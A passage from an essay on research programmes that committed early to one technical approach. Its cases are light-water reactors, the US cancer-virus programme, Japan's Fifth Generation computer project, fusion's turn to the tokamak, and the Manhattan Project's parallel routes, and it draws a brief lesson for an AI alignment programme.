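Shippingport was complete by late 1957 and ran successfully despite leaks and faulty valves. But according to Touran, its capital cost was about ten times that of an equivalent fossil fuel plant. Shippingport showed that a light water reactor could generate electricity on land, but not that it could do so at a competitive price.

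### Seventy gigawatts on trust

American utilities remained cautious. They ordered only one commercial-sized reactor between about 1958 and 1963, according to *Advanced Technology and Public Policy* (deLeon, 1979), a comparison of six national reactor programmes. In December 1963, a New Jersey utility announced that it would buy a 515-megawatt light-water plant from GE for Oyster Creek, and that the plant's electricity would be cheaper than coal power.

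GE had offered a turnkey contract, which set a fixed price for a finished plant and required the manufacturer to pay for any overrun. Its rival Westinghouse made similar offers. Historians count between 12 and 14 turnkey plants, depending on what they include. deLeon cites an estimate that the two companies lost more than $750 million on 12 of them.

The prices convinced other buyers that nuclear power had become economic. Utilities ordered six light-water reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 30 in 1967. Many of the later contracts had no fixed price, so the utility would bear any cost overruns. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history prepared for the US Energy Department, found that utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity by the time the first full-scale commercial plants started up in 1968 and 1969. That is more than 130 plants the size of Oyster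 Creek.

A utility that waited until about 1970 could therefore have seen what the first big plants cost to build and how well they ran. But demand for electricity was growing fast, and the turnkey prices made the technology look cheap because two manufacturers were willing to lose money to create a market. No government director ordered this rush, although the AEC had spent a decade trying to start one.

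Subsidies helped the American design spread abroad. A 1958 agreement between the United States and Euratom, the atomic energy organisation of six West European countries, offered financial support and enriched uranium for reactors of American types. West Germany had started late and could choose among designs that other countries had already demonstrated. For its first commercial-sized reactor, at Gundremmingen, two utilities chose a GE design over a British gas-graphite one, and the enriched fuel came through Euratom.

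France took longer to adopt the American light-water reactor. Its atomic energy commission had developed gas-graphite reactors, which ran on natural uranium and could make plutonium for weapons as well as electricity. By 1967 the state electricity company, EdF, was campaigning openly against them. It pointed to the falling cost of American plants, while French manufacturers feared they could not sell an isolated technology abroad. President de Gaulle's government decided that year to continue with gas-graphite, but late in 1969 his successor, Georges Pompidou, announced that France would build a light-water reactor under an American licence. The French manufacturer Framatome won a contract for a 900-megawatt plant at Fessenheim in 1970 and three more contracts in 1971.

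EdF was right that light water had become the safer commercial choice, but some of the American prices that impressed it came from contracts that were losing the sellers money.

### Why the lead kept growing

Cowan found several kinds of increasing returns in the industry, of which the most familiar is learning. Companies that have built a reactor make fewer mistakes on the next one, and operators who have run one for years know which parts wear out. Cowan reports that capital costs fell by about 10 per cent each time the number of plants built doubled. At that rate, the 64th plant would cost 53 per cent as much as the first. A rival type that started out equally expensive would then cost nearly twice as much as the leader, even if it had as much room to improve.

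Operators of the most common design also have more safety information to share. When one finds a cracked pipe, every owner of a similar reactor can check for the same fault, while the owner of an unusual reactor may have to discover its faults alone. Regulators, too, learn more about common designs. In Nuclear Engineering International, John Lindberg argues that safety rules were developed around light-water reactors and now make other types harder to license, especially in countries that follow the detailed American system.

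Light-water reactors also depended on cheap enriched fuel. The United States had already built enrichment plants for its weapons programme, so utilities did not have to pay for new ones. This removed much of the advantage of designs that burn natural uranium. Britain, France and Canada had chosen such designs partly because American law kept them from getting enriched uranium after the war. Once the United States was willing to supply it, they had much less reason to avoid light water.

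The evidence on learning is more mixed than Cowan's figure suggests. Gillespie and colleagues describe a "reverse learning curve", in which American plants became more expensive and took longer to build throughout the period. Both findings could be true if builders learned from experience but larger designs and stricter safety rules raised costs by more than that learning saved. About half the utilities that invested in nuclear power bought only one reactor, so they never got to apply what they had learned to another.

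Utilities bought light water reactors because they expected costs to fall, and manufacturers made that expectation believable by selling early reactors at a loss. If costs were rising overall, light water didn't win its market by becoming steadily cheaper. Utilities had placed most of their orders by the time they knew the real costs. A research programme could make the same mistake if its managers took a large budget or a confident forecast as evidence that an approach was working.

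### Was light water the worse reactor?

The main statistical evidence for heavy-water reactors is their load factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. In Cowan's figures, which run to 1987, heavy-water reactors averaged 73 per cent and light-water reactors 63 per cent. A heavy-water plant would therefore have produced about 16 per cent more electricity than a light-water plant of the same size. Canadian estimates also put the cost of power from heavy-water reactors lower, though Canada was selling the reactors.

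Canadian reactors hold their fuel in separate tubes, so operators can replace it while the plant is running, whereas a light-water plant has to shut down to refuel. This helps Canadian reactors reach a high load factor, but that alone doesn't make them cheap, because the gain has to offset the cost of the heavy water they use. Heavy water is expensive, and it was so scarce in 1959 that Canada had trouble operating its research facilities.

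Later figures also weaken the case. IAEA's *Cumulative Performance Factors for Non-Prototype Reactors up to 2003* gives lifetime averages:

| Type | Size | Reactors | Load factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy water | 600 megawatts or more | 18 | 80.0% |
| Pressurised light water | 600 megawatts or more | 187 | 75.5% |
| Heavy water | Under 600 megawatts | 19 | 66.0% |
| Pressurised light water | Under 600 megawatts | 24 | 78.5% |
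| British advanced gas-cooled | All sizes | 14 | 68.2% |

Large heavy-water plants were still ahead, but small ones were well behind. When each group is weighted by its years of operation, heavy water averages about 72 per cent and pressurised light water about 76 per cent. Reactors have kept improving since, and the average for all types reached 83.7 per cent in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). The poor light-water performance that Cowan recorded seems to have been due more to how the plants were run at the time than to any permanent fault. But operators have had far more practice with light water, so today's figures can't show how well heavy-water reactors would perform if the world had built 350 of them.

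Touran's simpler explanation for light water's success is that the early light-water power stations worked and most of those with unusual designs did not. Yankee Rowe, a light-water plant in Massachusetts, cost 23 per cent less than its builders had projected and then ran reliably. GE's first large plant, at Dresden in Illinois, also ran well. The sodium-graphite reactor at Hallam, Nebraska, failed when the cladding around its graphite ruptured. At Piqua, Ohio, the oily coolant left carbon deposits that jammed control rods and fuel. The Fermi-1 fast breeder near Detroit suffered a partial meltdown.

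Gillespie and colleagues agree that light water was the most economical and reliable type in two rounds of AEC trials, first of experimental reactors and then of demonstration plants. The AEC had narrowed its support to light water before utilities began buying commercial plants in large numbers. So the United States sensibly funded several approaches and dropped the ones that performed badly. This is the best evidence against the idea that the government picked light water and ignored the alternatives.

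But the trials compared technologies at different stages of development. Light water reactors had already been through years of intensive naval engineering, although some competitors had received military money too. The air force's nuclear aircraft programme, for example, cost about a billion dollars and produced the first molten-salt reactor, which uses liquid fuel. Touran notes that engineers have conclusively ruled out very few of the designs, and that most of the teams whose projects closed thought they needed another five to ten years. Developers usually say they needed more time when a project is cancelled, so this is weak evidence that any particular design would have succeeded.

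The gas-cooled reactor that the AEC built at Oak Ridge shows that a token alternative can produce little evidence. In 1956 the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC told it to develop such a plant, so that the country would not depend entirely on light-water reactors. The firms that designed it had no experience with gas-cooled reactors, and the team felt little commitment to the project because the order had come from above. Costs rose sharply, and the AEC cancelled the project in 1966, just before workers were due to load the fuel. By then the country had paid for most of the project, but it got hardly any evidence about the gas-cooled approach.

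That year the AEC also decided to focus its reactor research on the sodium-cooled fast breeder, which can produce more fuel than it uses. Over the next few years Milton Shaw, who ran its reactor development, stopped at least three other programmes that Touran considers somewhat promising, including molten salt. Congress cancelled the planned breeder demonstration plant, at Clinch River in Tennessee, in the early 1980s. Light water had already won by 1966, but Shaw's decisions left the country with fewer alternatives when the costs of light-water reactors rose.

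Cowan concedes that nobody can prove light water was inferior, because no rival received the same development. Gas-graphite came closest to receiving it, but after 15 years of work in Britain and France, EdF, which operated the French plants, still wanted to replace it. Heavy water is more likely to have been the better alternative, but its record is only about as good as light water's. On this evidence, the reactor market settled on one design early and became very hard to change, but it remains unproven that the design was the wrong one.

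### One Canadian design, three British ones

Canada put its money into a single approach and did well. Its researchers were responsible for studying heavy water during the war, and they kept to it afterwards because they knew it and because Canada had plenty of natural uranium but no access to enriched fuel. In 1953 the state company Atomic Energy of Canada began planning a small demonstration plant, which started up in 1962 and produced 22 megawatts. By the early 1970s Canada generated more nuclear power per head than any other country.

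This was slower than the American programme, although Canada was not especially cautious. It announced its first full-scale reactor in 1959, three years before its small one first ran. By the time it had large plants to show foreign buyers, American companies had taken most of the market. Canada sold some reactors abroad, but heavy-water reactors now provide only 6 per cent of the world's nuclear capacity. Canada has turned to light water for its newest plant, a small GE-type reactor at Darlington, Ontario. The World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* lists its construction as starting in June 2026.

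Britain began with a clear lead. Calder Hall was the world's first large nuclear power station, and in 1959 British firms won export orders from Japan and Italy. The government had ordered a dozen gas-graphite stations, then greatly increased their planned output after the Suez crisis raised fears of an oil shortage. The reactors competed less well with coal than planners had expected, and in 1964 the government told its Atomic Energy Authority to standardise on a more efficient type.

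The Authority considered an American light-water design but chose its own advanced gas-cooled reactor. Serious problems delayed construction. In 1973 the state electricity board asked to buy American light-water reactors, but in 1974 the government chose a third British design, cooled by ordinary water and moderated by heavy water. That design had problems too, and the board again asked for light-water reactors. Britain eventually built one. In 2025 the country's remaining fleet was that reactor and eight advanced gas-cooled reactors, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Performance Report 2025*.

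Britain finished many reactors, including 14 advanced gas-cooled ones, but none of its designs became a lasting export. Each time Britain switched designs, builders and operators lost some of what they had learned. The number of British industrial groups building reactors fell from five to three by 1962, to two in 1967 and to one in 1973. The IAEA's *Permanent Shutdown Reactors* lists 44 closed gas-graphite reactors worldwide, more than five times as many as are still running.

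Britain was willing to change course, but it kept replacing a disappointing domestic design with another that had barely been tried, and critics at the time complained that the Authority put all its research into one technology. France switched only once, to a type that other countries had already built at full scale. For a programme to be able to leave its main approach, somebody inside or outside it therefore needs to have tested an alternative by then.

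deLeon concluded that keeping several technical options open usually gave a country its best chance of an efficient reactor, with Canada as the exception. An early start gave no reliable advantage. He thought that cooperation between researchers, manufacturers and utilities mattered more. The American and Canadian governments made manufacturers and utilities invest their own money, which gave the eventual users of a reactor a strong voice in its design. In Britain and France the state research body stayed in charge after it should have handed over to them. With only six countries, and so many differences between them, these are reasonable suggestions rather than firm results.

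### Urgency, military purpose and subsidy

Military work gave light-water reactors a head start in the United States. Without submarines, American engineers would have had much less reason to develop a compact water-cooled reactor by 1953, and without nuclear weapons the country would not have had large enrichment plants to supply its fuel. In Britain and France, military work favoured gas-graphite reactors instead, because the governments wanted plutonium for bombs. deLeon found no consistent link between a military programme and commercial success, since Canada and West Germany developed workable power reactors without one. The navy's needs explain why the Americans had a light-water reactor ready, but they explain much less of why the rest of the world bought it.

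Only some subsidies favoured light-water reactors. The AEC's demonstration programme paid for research and fuel for several types, so for about ten years federal money kept more types in contention in the United States than utilities would have. A 1957 law limiting owners' liability for accidents encouraged nuclear power in general, because it applied to every type of reactor. Gillespie and colleagues estimate, with much uncertainty, that by 2005 this protection had been worth at least as much as all the AEC's research on civilian power reactors between 1954 and 1972. The Euratom support, the cheap enriched fuel and the manufacturers' losses on turnkey plants did favour light water, and they came just as foreign buyers were choosing reactors.

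Urgency is harder to separate from the other factors, because it affected several decisions in different ways. Rickover was in a great hurry but still tested two reactors. At Shippingport, the wish for quick results made an existing naval design much more attractive than an unproven one that might suit a power station better. In the late 1960s the hurry came mostly from private utilities, which committed to 70 gigawatts before anyone had run a full-scale commercial plant. Those commitments did more to settle the market than any government deadline had. A slower AEC could have given its other designs more time, but it might not have stopped the utilities' rush.

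The British government was also in a hurry. It wanted something to export and feared running out of fuel, so it committed itself to gas-graphite reactors in 1955, before Calder Hall had opened. In both countries, officials wanted a power reactor quickly, so they took the one that military engineers had already developed.

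## Which other large programmes backed one approach, and what did it cost?

The Americans who chose light-water reactors for power stations at least knew that one already powered a submarine. The people who ran the search for human cancer viruses, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the fusion energy programme had to choose an approach before anyone had reached the goal. Critics have since used all three as warnings against choosing too early.

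### A vaccine against cancer

Peyton Rous showed in 1911 that a virus could cause tumours in chickens, but few cancer researchers took much interest for the next forty years. In 1953 other laboratories confirmed that Ludwik Gross had given mice leukaemia with a virus. Researchers soon found more leukaemia viruses in mice, and another mouse virus that produced 23 types of tumour in hamsters. If viruses also caused some human cancers, vaccines might prevent them.

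Baker's *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* describes how the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the US government's main cancer research body, took up this idea. Baker helped plan the work and later ran the institute, so he is well informed but not neutral. In 1958 Congress added $1 million for virus research to an NCI budget of $27.8 million, and the institute gave it out as ordinary grants. In 1964 the institute received $10 million for a dedicated programme, which began with leukaemia and later covered all cancers as the Special Virus Cancer Program. Baker told The Cancer Letter that the money arrived before there was a plan. When the institute's director asked how to spend it, Baker and two colleagues took three weeks to work out an answer.

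A few scientist-administrators therefore made the choice, and their best evidence came from animals. That September the NIH Record (1964), a staff newspaper, reported "new clues" to the possible role of viruses in human leukaemia, but nobody had isolated a human leukaemia virus. *Special Virus-Cancer Program*, a critical article from the programme's eighth year, observed that the managers had borrowed their planning methods from space and military projects. They paid for most of the work through contracts, which let the institute decide what was done and who did it. By the early 1970s they were spending roughly $50 million a year. In December 1971 President Nixon started the "war on cancer" by signing the National Cancer Act, which authorised about $1.5 billion over three years for cancer research of all kinds. Some supporters of the Act hoped for a cure by 1976.

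Nobody had an easy way to test whether human cancer viruses existed. If a search found nothing, there might be no virus, or researchers might have looked for the wrong one. One funded team surveyed cancer patients for adenoviruses, a family that can cause tumours in newborn hamsters, and found nothing. The team then moved on to retroviruses, which copy their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect, according to the memoir *Steve Oroszlan*. So the programme could drop one family of viruses quite easily, but a negative result did little to discredit the search as a whole.

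The virus programme took about a tenth of the NCI's budget, and the institute kept funding rival lines of cancer research, including chemotherapy trials and studies of cancer-causing chemicals, as well as ordinary grants. Research narrowed mostly within virology, where managers favoured retroviruses and a small group of contractors. In 1974 a review committee under the geneticist Norton Zinder complained that insiders controlled the contracts, and that scientists had not known enough in 1964 to justify such a narrowly targeted effort. The institute opened the contracts to more outside review, and by the end of the 1970s it no longer ran a separate virus programme.

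The programme's general idea was partly right, since viruses cause about 10.8 per cent of human cancers, according to *Oncogenes and RNA splicing of human tumor viruses*. But the most important ones were not the retroviruses that the programme favoured. Harald zur Hausen, working in Germany, proposed in 1976 that papillomaviruses cause cervical cancer, and researchers identified the main cancer-causing types in tumours in the early 1980s, as *Viral oncogenesis in cancer* recounts. Papillomaviruses do not grow in ordinary cell cultures, so the standard way of isolating a virus would have missed them. Baruch Blumberg came across the hepatitis B virus, a major cause of liver cancer, while studying inherited differences in blood proteins. Vaccines now exist against both, so other people achieved the programme's original goal with different methods.

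### What the virus hunters found instead

After failing to find a virus passing between patients, Robert Huebner, one of the programme's leaders, and George Todaro suggested in 1969 that everyone inherits dormant cancer genes left behind by ancient viruses. They called these oncogenes. Scheffler and Aviles (2022), in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory*, trace the idea to the way the NCI planned and ran its virus work. Huebner and Todaro were wrong about where these genes came from. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that the gene that makes Rous's virus cause tumours is an altered copy of a normal chicken gene, which the virus had picked up from a cell. Researchers then found many more such genes, and Vogt (2026), in *Cancer Genes*, notes that several became the basis of successful targeted drugs.

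Luck was only part of the reason tumour viruses led there. Fan (2011), in *Cell Transformation by RNA Viruses*, explains that researchers could purify a virus and study its few genes at a time when they could not isolate a single gene from a cell. This made tumour viruses an excellent way to study cancer, even though focusing on them was the wrong approach to preventing it.

HIV research benefited too. In 1970 two laboratories discovered reverse transcriptase, the enzyme retroviruses use to turn their RNA into DNA. According to *Retroviral Antisense Transcripts and Genes*, that discovery played a key role in identifying HIV and designing drugs against it. Baker adds that the NCI had paid to standardise cell lines, many of which were contaminated or mislabelled, and to produce viruses, antibodies and other materials that no company then sold. He quotes James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's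 structure, who in 1982 called the programme's reputation for failure an "unfair public misconception".

The defence makes a strong case that the science was valuable, but a weaker one that the country needed this programme to get it. Some of the best work on tumour viruses began before 1964 or ran on ordinary grants, and more grants might have produced the same discoveries for less money. Planners also cannot count on such by-products. Foray's *The Public Research System and the Issue of Directionality* cites a recent study of the Apollo programme that detected no technological benefit to firms near NASA's contractors. In the cancer programme, the general-purpose materials were probably the safest part of the investment, because biologists could use them whichever theory turned out to be right.

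### Japan's bet on logic

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started a ten-year project to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and converse with people in ordinary language. Earlier generations of computers had used valves, transistors, integrated circuits and then very dense chips, so the ministry called its machine the fifth generation. Japanese companies had done well by making computers compatible with IBM's, but officials wanted Japan to lead. Over the ten years the government spent a little over ¥50 billion, about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates.

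A committee of academics, officials and company researchers spent about three years on the plan. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who worked at a government laboratory, persuaded the committee to build everything on logic programming. In a logic language such as Prolog, the programmer writes facts ("Ann is Ben's mother", "Ben is Clara's father") and rules ("a parent's mother is a grandmother") instead of the step-by-step instructions used in most languages, and the computer works out that Ann is Clara's grandmother. Fuchi thought one such language could serve for databases, translation and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Many processors could also, in principle, work on different rules at once.

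The case for logic programming was its elegance. Nobody had used it on anything close to the scale the project required, and the plan did not include testing it against another approach. Fuchi, who had argued for it, became research director of the new central institute, ICOT, where he led researchers on loan from the big computer companies. He was therefore also the person best placed to notice that the approach wasn't working.

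The planners judged progress by the speed of logical deduction, which was easy to measure but the wrong measure to use. Their target was between 100 million and one billion deductions a second, when an ordinary workstation made about 100,000. ICOT's last machines, some with hundreds of processors, reached around the bottom of that range. By then conventional chips had become so much faster and cheaper that few customers had reason to buy a special computer for logic. The project demonstrated programs for legal reasoning, protein analysis and the board game Go, among others, but never found an application that needed such a computer.

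The project's two bets, logic programming and parallel processing, also conflicted. Prolog looks for an answer by trying one rule and going back to try another if the first fails, which is hard to organise across hundreds of processors. ICOT's researchers therefore switched to a language in which the computer commits to one rule and discards the others. This made parallel programs practical, but programmers lost the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive for AI. A small trial before 1982 might have exposed the conflict, although the new kind of language was only just emerging.

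### Did the bet hold anyone back?

Japan lost less from the Fifth Generation project than its fame suggests. The companies lent ICOT some good people but kept making conventional computers, and MITI ran a separate supercomputer project at the same time. By the late 1980s, Hitachi alone was spending each year on research several times the project's ten-year budget. Japanese firms did fall behind in personal computers and packaged software, but the project was not aimed at those markets, so a better choice of programming language would hardly have helped.

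Other governments copied Japan's urgency. The United States began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years, and Britain began the Alvey Programme in 1984. Both were much broader than the Japanese project, and the American one paid for chips, self-driving vehicles and several kinds of parallel computer. Some European laboratories did take up logic programming in earnest. Governments and companies also shared the wider assumption that an intelligent machine would run on rules written by people, and they spent heavily on expert systems, which had mostly disappointed their buyers by the end of the 1980s. But the boom in expert systems started before the Japanese project, so only a little of the blame belongs to the project.

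Logic programming was the wrong choice for MITI, but no better approach was ready in 1982. Kunihiko Fukushima, at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, had published a design for an image-recognising neural network in 1980, and networks descended from the same ideas transformed AI after 2012. But if MITI had given him the ¥50 billion, he would probably not have got very far, because the computers of the 1980s were thousands of times too slow and nobody had the millions of labelled pictures that later networks learned from.

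Logic computing was also easy to abandon. The funding ended on schedule, and ICOT gave away its software and spent two more years adapting it to ordinary computers. MITI's next programme, Real World Computing, included neural networks. No customer had made a decades-long commitment to logic computers, and most of the researchers went back to their companies.

### Why fusion researchers chose the tokamak

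Fusion power would come from joining light atomic nuclei, the process that powers the sun. The fuel must be hotter than 100 million degrees, so most researchers use magnetic fields to hold it away from the reactor walls. At such temperatures it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. In the 1960s Princeton's fusion laboratory worked on the stellarator, which shapes the magnetic field with twisted coils outside the plasma. Soviet physicists had developed the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine in which a strong electric current through the plasma supplies part of the field.

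In 1968 the Soviet tokamak team announced plasma temperatures far above anyone else's, and many Western scientists did not believe them. The following year a rival British group took its own laser equipment to Moscow, measured the plasma and confirmed the claim, at little cost. Princeton's stellarators had been losing heat badly, and the laboratory "almost immediately switched to tokamaks", according to *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (2024). Most of the world's fusion researchers followed without a government order, and on much better evidence than the planners of the cancer or computer programmes had.

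Then the oil shortages of the 1970s brought large sums of federal money, and for some years the United States could afford both big tokamaks and rivals to them. The trouble came when the budget shrank. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, reported in 1995 that tight money had driven the programme to narrow, and that many fusion researchers thought it had done so prematurely. Its chapter *Alternate Concepts for Fusion Energy* records what became of the other designs:

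| Design | American machine | Spent on construction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror | MFTF-B | $372 million | Closed in 1986, on completion |
| Reversed field pinch | CPRF | $58 million | Cancelled during construction, 1992 |
| Stellarator | ATF | $19 million | Ran intermittently, mothballed in 1994 |
| Field-reversed configuration | LSX | $14 million | Barely ran, then went to work on refuelling tokamaks |

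The Energy Department mothballed the mirror machine the day after workers finished it. Smaller mirrors had given poor results by then, and running this one would have cost tens of millions of dollars a year, so there was a case for stopping. But the country had spent $372 million and still didn't know whether the design would work at full size, much as with the gas-cooled reactor at Oak Ridge.

By 1994 the department was spending about $1.2 million a year on new concepts and $4 million on inertial fusion, which compresses a pellet of fuel with lasers or particle beams. Officials had let researchers know not to propose work on rivals to the tokamak. According to a 1992 advisory panel, they reasoned that a successful small experiment would need a larger one, and there would be no money for it. So an alternative could never earn further support, because the department would not pay for the results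 needed to judge it. By the chapter's estimate, less than $20 million a year, about 5 per cent of the fusion budget, would have bought substantial information about the alternatives.

### One very large machine

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev started ITER in 1985 as a joint project to build a tokamak big enough to produce far more heat than it takes in. The partners now also include the European Union, Japan, China, India and South Korea. When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected the first plasma in 2016. Under the schedule ITER's managers presented in 2024, research will start in 2034. The European Court of Auditors estimated Europe's share of the cost at €25.8 billion, up by €4.2 billion, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026). Assembly in southern France has at least sped up. Workers installed the seventh of the reactor vessel's nine sections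 in late November 2026, and the last two should follow in 2027, according to *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (Voltgrid News, 2026).

*Fusion Research with a Future*, a 1990s essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, warned that ITER would take so much American money that the country could not seriously explore other concepts for at least ten years. But Congress pulled the United States out in 1998, and the country rejoined in 2003. Europe has paid the largest share throughout and would now find it hardest to withdraw.

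The timing of the choice can fairly be criticised. *Stellarators as a Fast Path to Fusion* (2021) points out that ITER began in 1985, three years before physicists found a solution to one of the stellarator's main faults, the leakage of particles through ripples in its magnetic field. Physicists also identified two important limits on tokamaks in 1988. Once ITER's seven partners had agreed on who would build which part, such findings could change details of the machine but not its type.

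### Did the tokamak simply win?

Tokamaks have the best record in magnetic fusion, and had it before the cuts. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment knew of no alternative that looked superior, and only the stellarator had come close to the tokamak's temperatures and confinement. A stellarator's plasma is far harder to calculate because, unlike a tokamak's, it is not the same all the way round the ring. Engineers needed powerful computers to design stellarator coils that worked, and more money could not have bought those computers in 1970. The critics may still be right that a quite different and much cheaper design went undiscovered because tokamaks took the funds, but nobody has produced such a design.

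However, a field can choose the best approach for its next experiment without choosing the best one for its final goal. The contest measured how well each machine held a hot plasma, while an electricity company would care about cost and reliability. The same 1995 chapter lists the tokamak's likely drawbacks as a power station, including low power for its size, great complexity and very large units. The current in the plasma can also collapse suddenly. *Curl-free magnetic fields for stellarator optimization* (2019) says that these disruptions put severe stress on the machine, and that engineers must find a reliable way to avoid them before tokamak power becomes practical. Disruptions are hard to provoke in a stellarator.

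The stellarator came back because laboratories in Germany and Japan had never given it up. Germany's Wendelstein 7-X, a stellarator that started in 2015, has reached a higher triple product than any magnetic machine other than tokamaks. The triple product is the plasma's density times its temperature times how long it keeps its heat, and it is the usual measure of how close a machine is to useful fusion. Laser fusion survived in the United States because the nuclear weapons programme wanted it. In December 2022, a fuel pellet at the weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, released more energy than the laser beams had delivered to it.

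Private money has since widened the range of approaches much further. Companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026), while American federal funding is around $800 million a year. Of 56 companies surveyed, 48 per cent work on magnetic confinement, 21 per cent on inertial fusion and 14 per cent on a mix of the two. The four largest fundraisers are each backing a different design. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a tokamak, Proxima Fusion is designing a stellarator, and Inertia Enterprises uses lasers. Helion Energy raised $465 million for a field-reversed configuration, a type the Energy Department had abandoned because it lacked $3 million a year to fund it.

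Governments have followed. The US Energy Department has funded a wide range of compact designs since 2014, which Lobner (2021) calls a significant change. The European Commission's first fusion strategy, published on 2 December 2026, favours no particular technology and proposes two pilot facilities, one magnetic and one inertial (World Nuclear News, *EU launches fusion energy strategy*, 2026). The EU will also keep supporting ITER. None of these machines has yet sold any electricity, and fusion remains unproven at commercial scale (Marshall, *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*, 2026). The tokamak may still turn out to be the right choice for power stations too.

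### Three different kinds of loss

These programmes had quite different outcomes, although critics usually complain that each backed one approach and failed. The table compares the programmes on the three conditions for inferior lock-in.

| Programme | Did the field converge? | Was a rival better? | How hard was it to leave? | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer viruses | Only within virology | Yes, for finding human cancer viruses | About ten years and a hostile review | Wrong bet with useful by-products |
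| Fifth Generation | Only inside the project | Yes in hindsight, but not ready in 1982 | Easy | Wrong bet that the rest of the world did not copy |
| Tokamaks | Largely, from about 1970 | Unproven | Decades | Defensible bet that starved alternatives |

None of these programmes clearly locked in an inferior approach. Fusion comes closest, although it had the best evidence for its choice. Most of the avoidable damage there came from cutting the alternatives to almost nothing, when a twentieth of the budget would have kept several going.

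In every case, people the programme did not control limited the losses. Zur Hausen was in Germany, Fukushima worked for a broadcaster, and stellarators and laser fusion had sponsors with their own goals. An American crash programme for alignment might leave fewer such people outside its control, because many of the specialists already work for a handful of companies in one country.

### The cases nobody writes about

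People remember these programmes because they were expensive and disappointing, so they are a poor guide to how often backing one approach fails. Suppose 100 programmes each back one approach and 20 fail. If historians write about 15 of the 20 failures but only 8 of the 80 successes, 65 per cent of the published cases will be failures, though the true rate is 20 per cent. The choice of examples can also make failure look too rare, since advocates of crash programmes nearly always cite the atomic bomb and the Moon landings.

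Even a complete list would not show what the money might otherwise have achieved. Foray calls such a mission "a highly selected episode with no obvious counterfactual". Governments launch crash programmes when a problem is urgent and ordinary research has not solved it, so these programmes tend to take on harder problems than the average grant, and a high failure rate would partly reflect that. Foray also remarks that a single surge of research seems never to have succeeded in the pharmaceutical industry, which supports scepticism about crash programmes but is an impression rather than a count.

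MITI's record illustrates the bias. From 1976 to 1980 the ministry brought the same big computer companies together to develop ways to make denser chips, and many historians credit that project with helping Japan take the lead in computer memory soon afterwards. Its supercomputer project of the 1980s produced respectable machines and is now almost forgotten. When a government proposes to direct research, people bring up the Fifth Generation rather than either of these projects.

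## How did some crash programmes keep several approaches alive?

The Manhattan Project was hurried and centrally directed, but its managers pursued several approaches at once. They built factories for rival methods and kept a second bomb design going in case the first one failed, which it partly did. The American government did something similar with COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. A crash programme can therefore avoid choosing an approach too early, though it is harder to explain what made that possible in these two cases.

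### Betting on the slower horse

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split and set off others in a chain reaction. In 1941 American physicists knew of two such materials. One was uranium-235, which is hard to extract from natural uranium because its atoms differ only slightly in mass from the rest. The other was plutonium, which forms inside a reactor. Chemists could separate plutonium much more easily, but it was so new that they knew almost nothing else about it.

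The government started slowly. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt in 1939, and officials spent most of the next two years on small grants and review committees. Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of wartime science, added practical engineers to one of these committees to get an estimate of time and cost, but they refused to guess. The physicist Arthur Compton then suggested three to five years and hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody objected. The project took less than four years and had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945.

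Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, studied how the Manhattan Project's managers dealt with uncertainty. By 1941, scientists had identified seven ways to separate uranium-235. In May 1942, James Conant told Vannevar Bush, his superior, that five production methods looked equally promising, but that one might deliver six months or a year sooner than another. Discarding any of them then might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". General Leslie Groves, who took over the project that September, thought that if one method was good and another promising, he should build both, because time mattered more than money.

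In October, scientists in Chicago told Groves that their estimate of the material needed for each bomb was correct to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for between ten and a thousand guests. Even so, by November the project's leaders had decided to go from research to full-scale production without waiting for pilot plants.

| Route to bomb material | How it worked | Cost to the end of 1945 |
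|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Uranium gas passed through fine barriers, which lighter molecules cross slightly faster | $512 million |
| Electromagnetic separation | Magnets bent a beam of charged uranium atoms, the lighter ones more sharply | $478 million |
| Thermal diffusion (added in 1944) | Lighter molecules drifted towards the hot wall of a pipe | $16 million |
| Plutonium | Reactors turned ordinary uranium into plutonium | $390 million |

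The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the bombs, cost $74 million, about 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's total. Keeping a spare bomb design was therefore much cheaper than keeping a spare factory.

### The plutonium gun fails

Work on the laboratory began in March 1943, and its scientists gave priority to a gun that would fire one piece of bomb material into another. They concentrated on a gun for plutonium because they expected the design to work for uranium with minor changes. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, also put a small group on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. An even smaller group worked on a fusion bomb that nobody expected to finish during the war.

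In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. The plutonium atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which had come from a particle accelerator. In a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of material into another, the chain reaction would start before the two pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. Measurements until July gave the same result, leaving the project without a usable design for a plutonium bomb. The gun design could still work with uranium, but the project didn't have enough because none of the uranium plants was working well enough.

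Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. In case the measurements were wrong, he told Groves on 18 July that for the next month the laboratory should remain able to return to the plutonium gun without losing more than a month's work.

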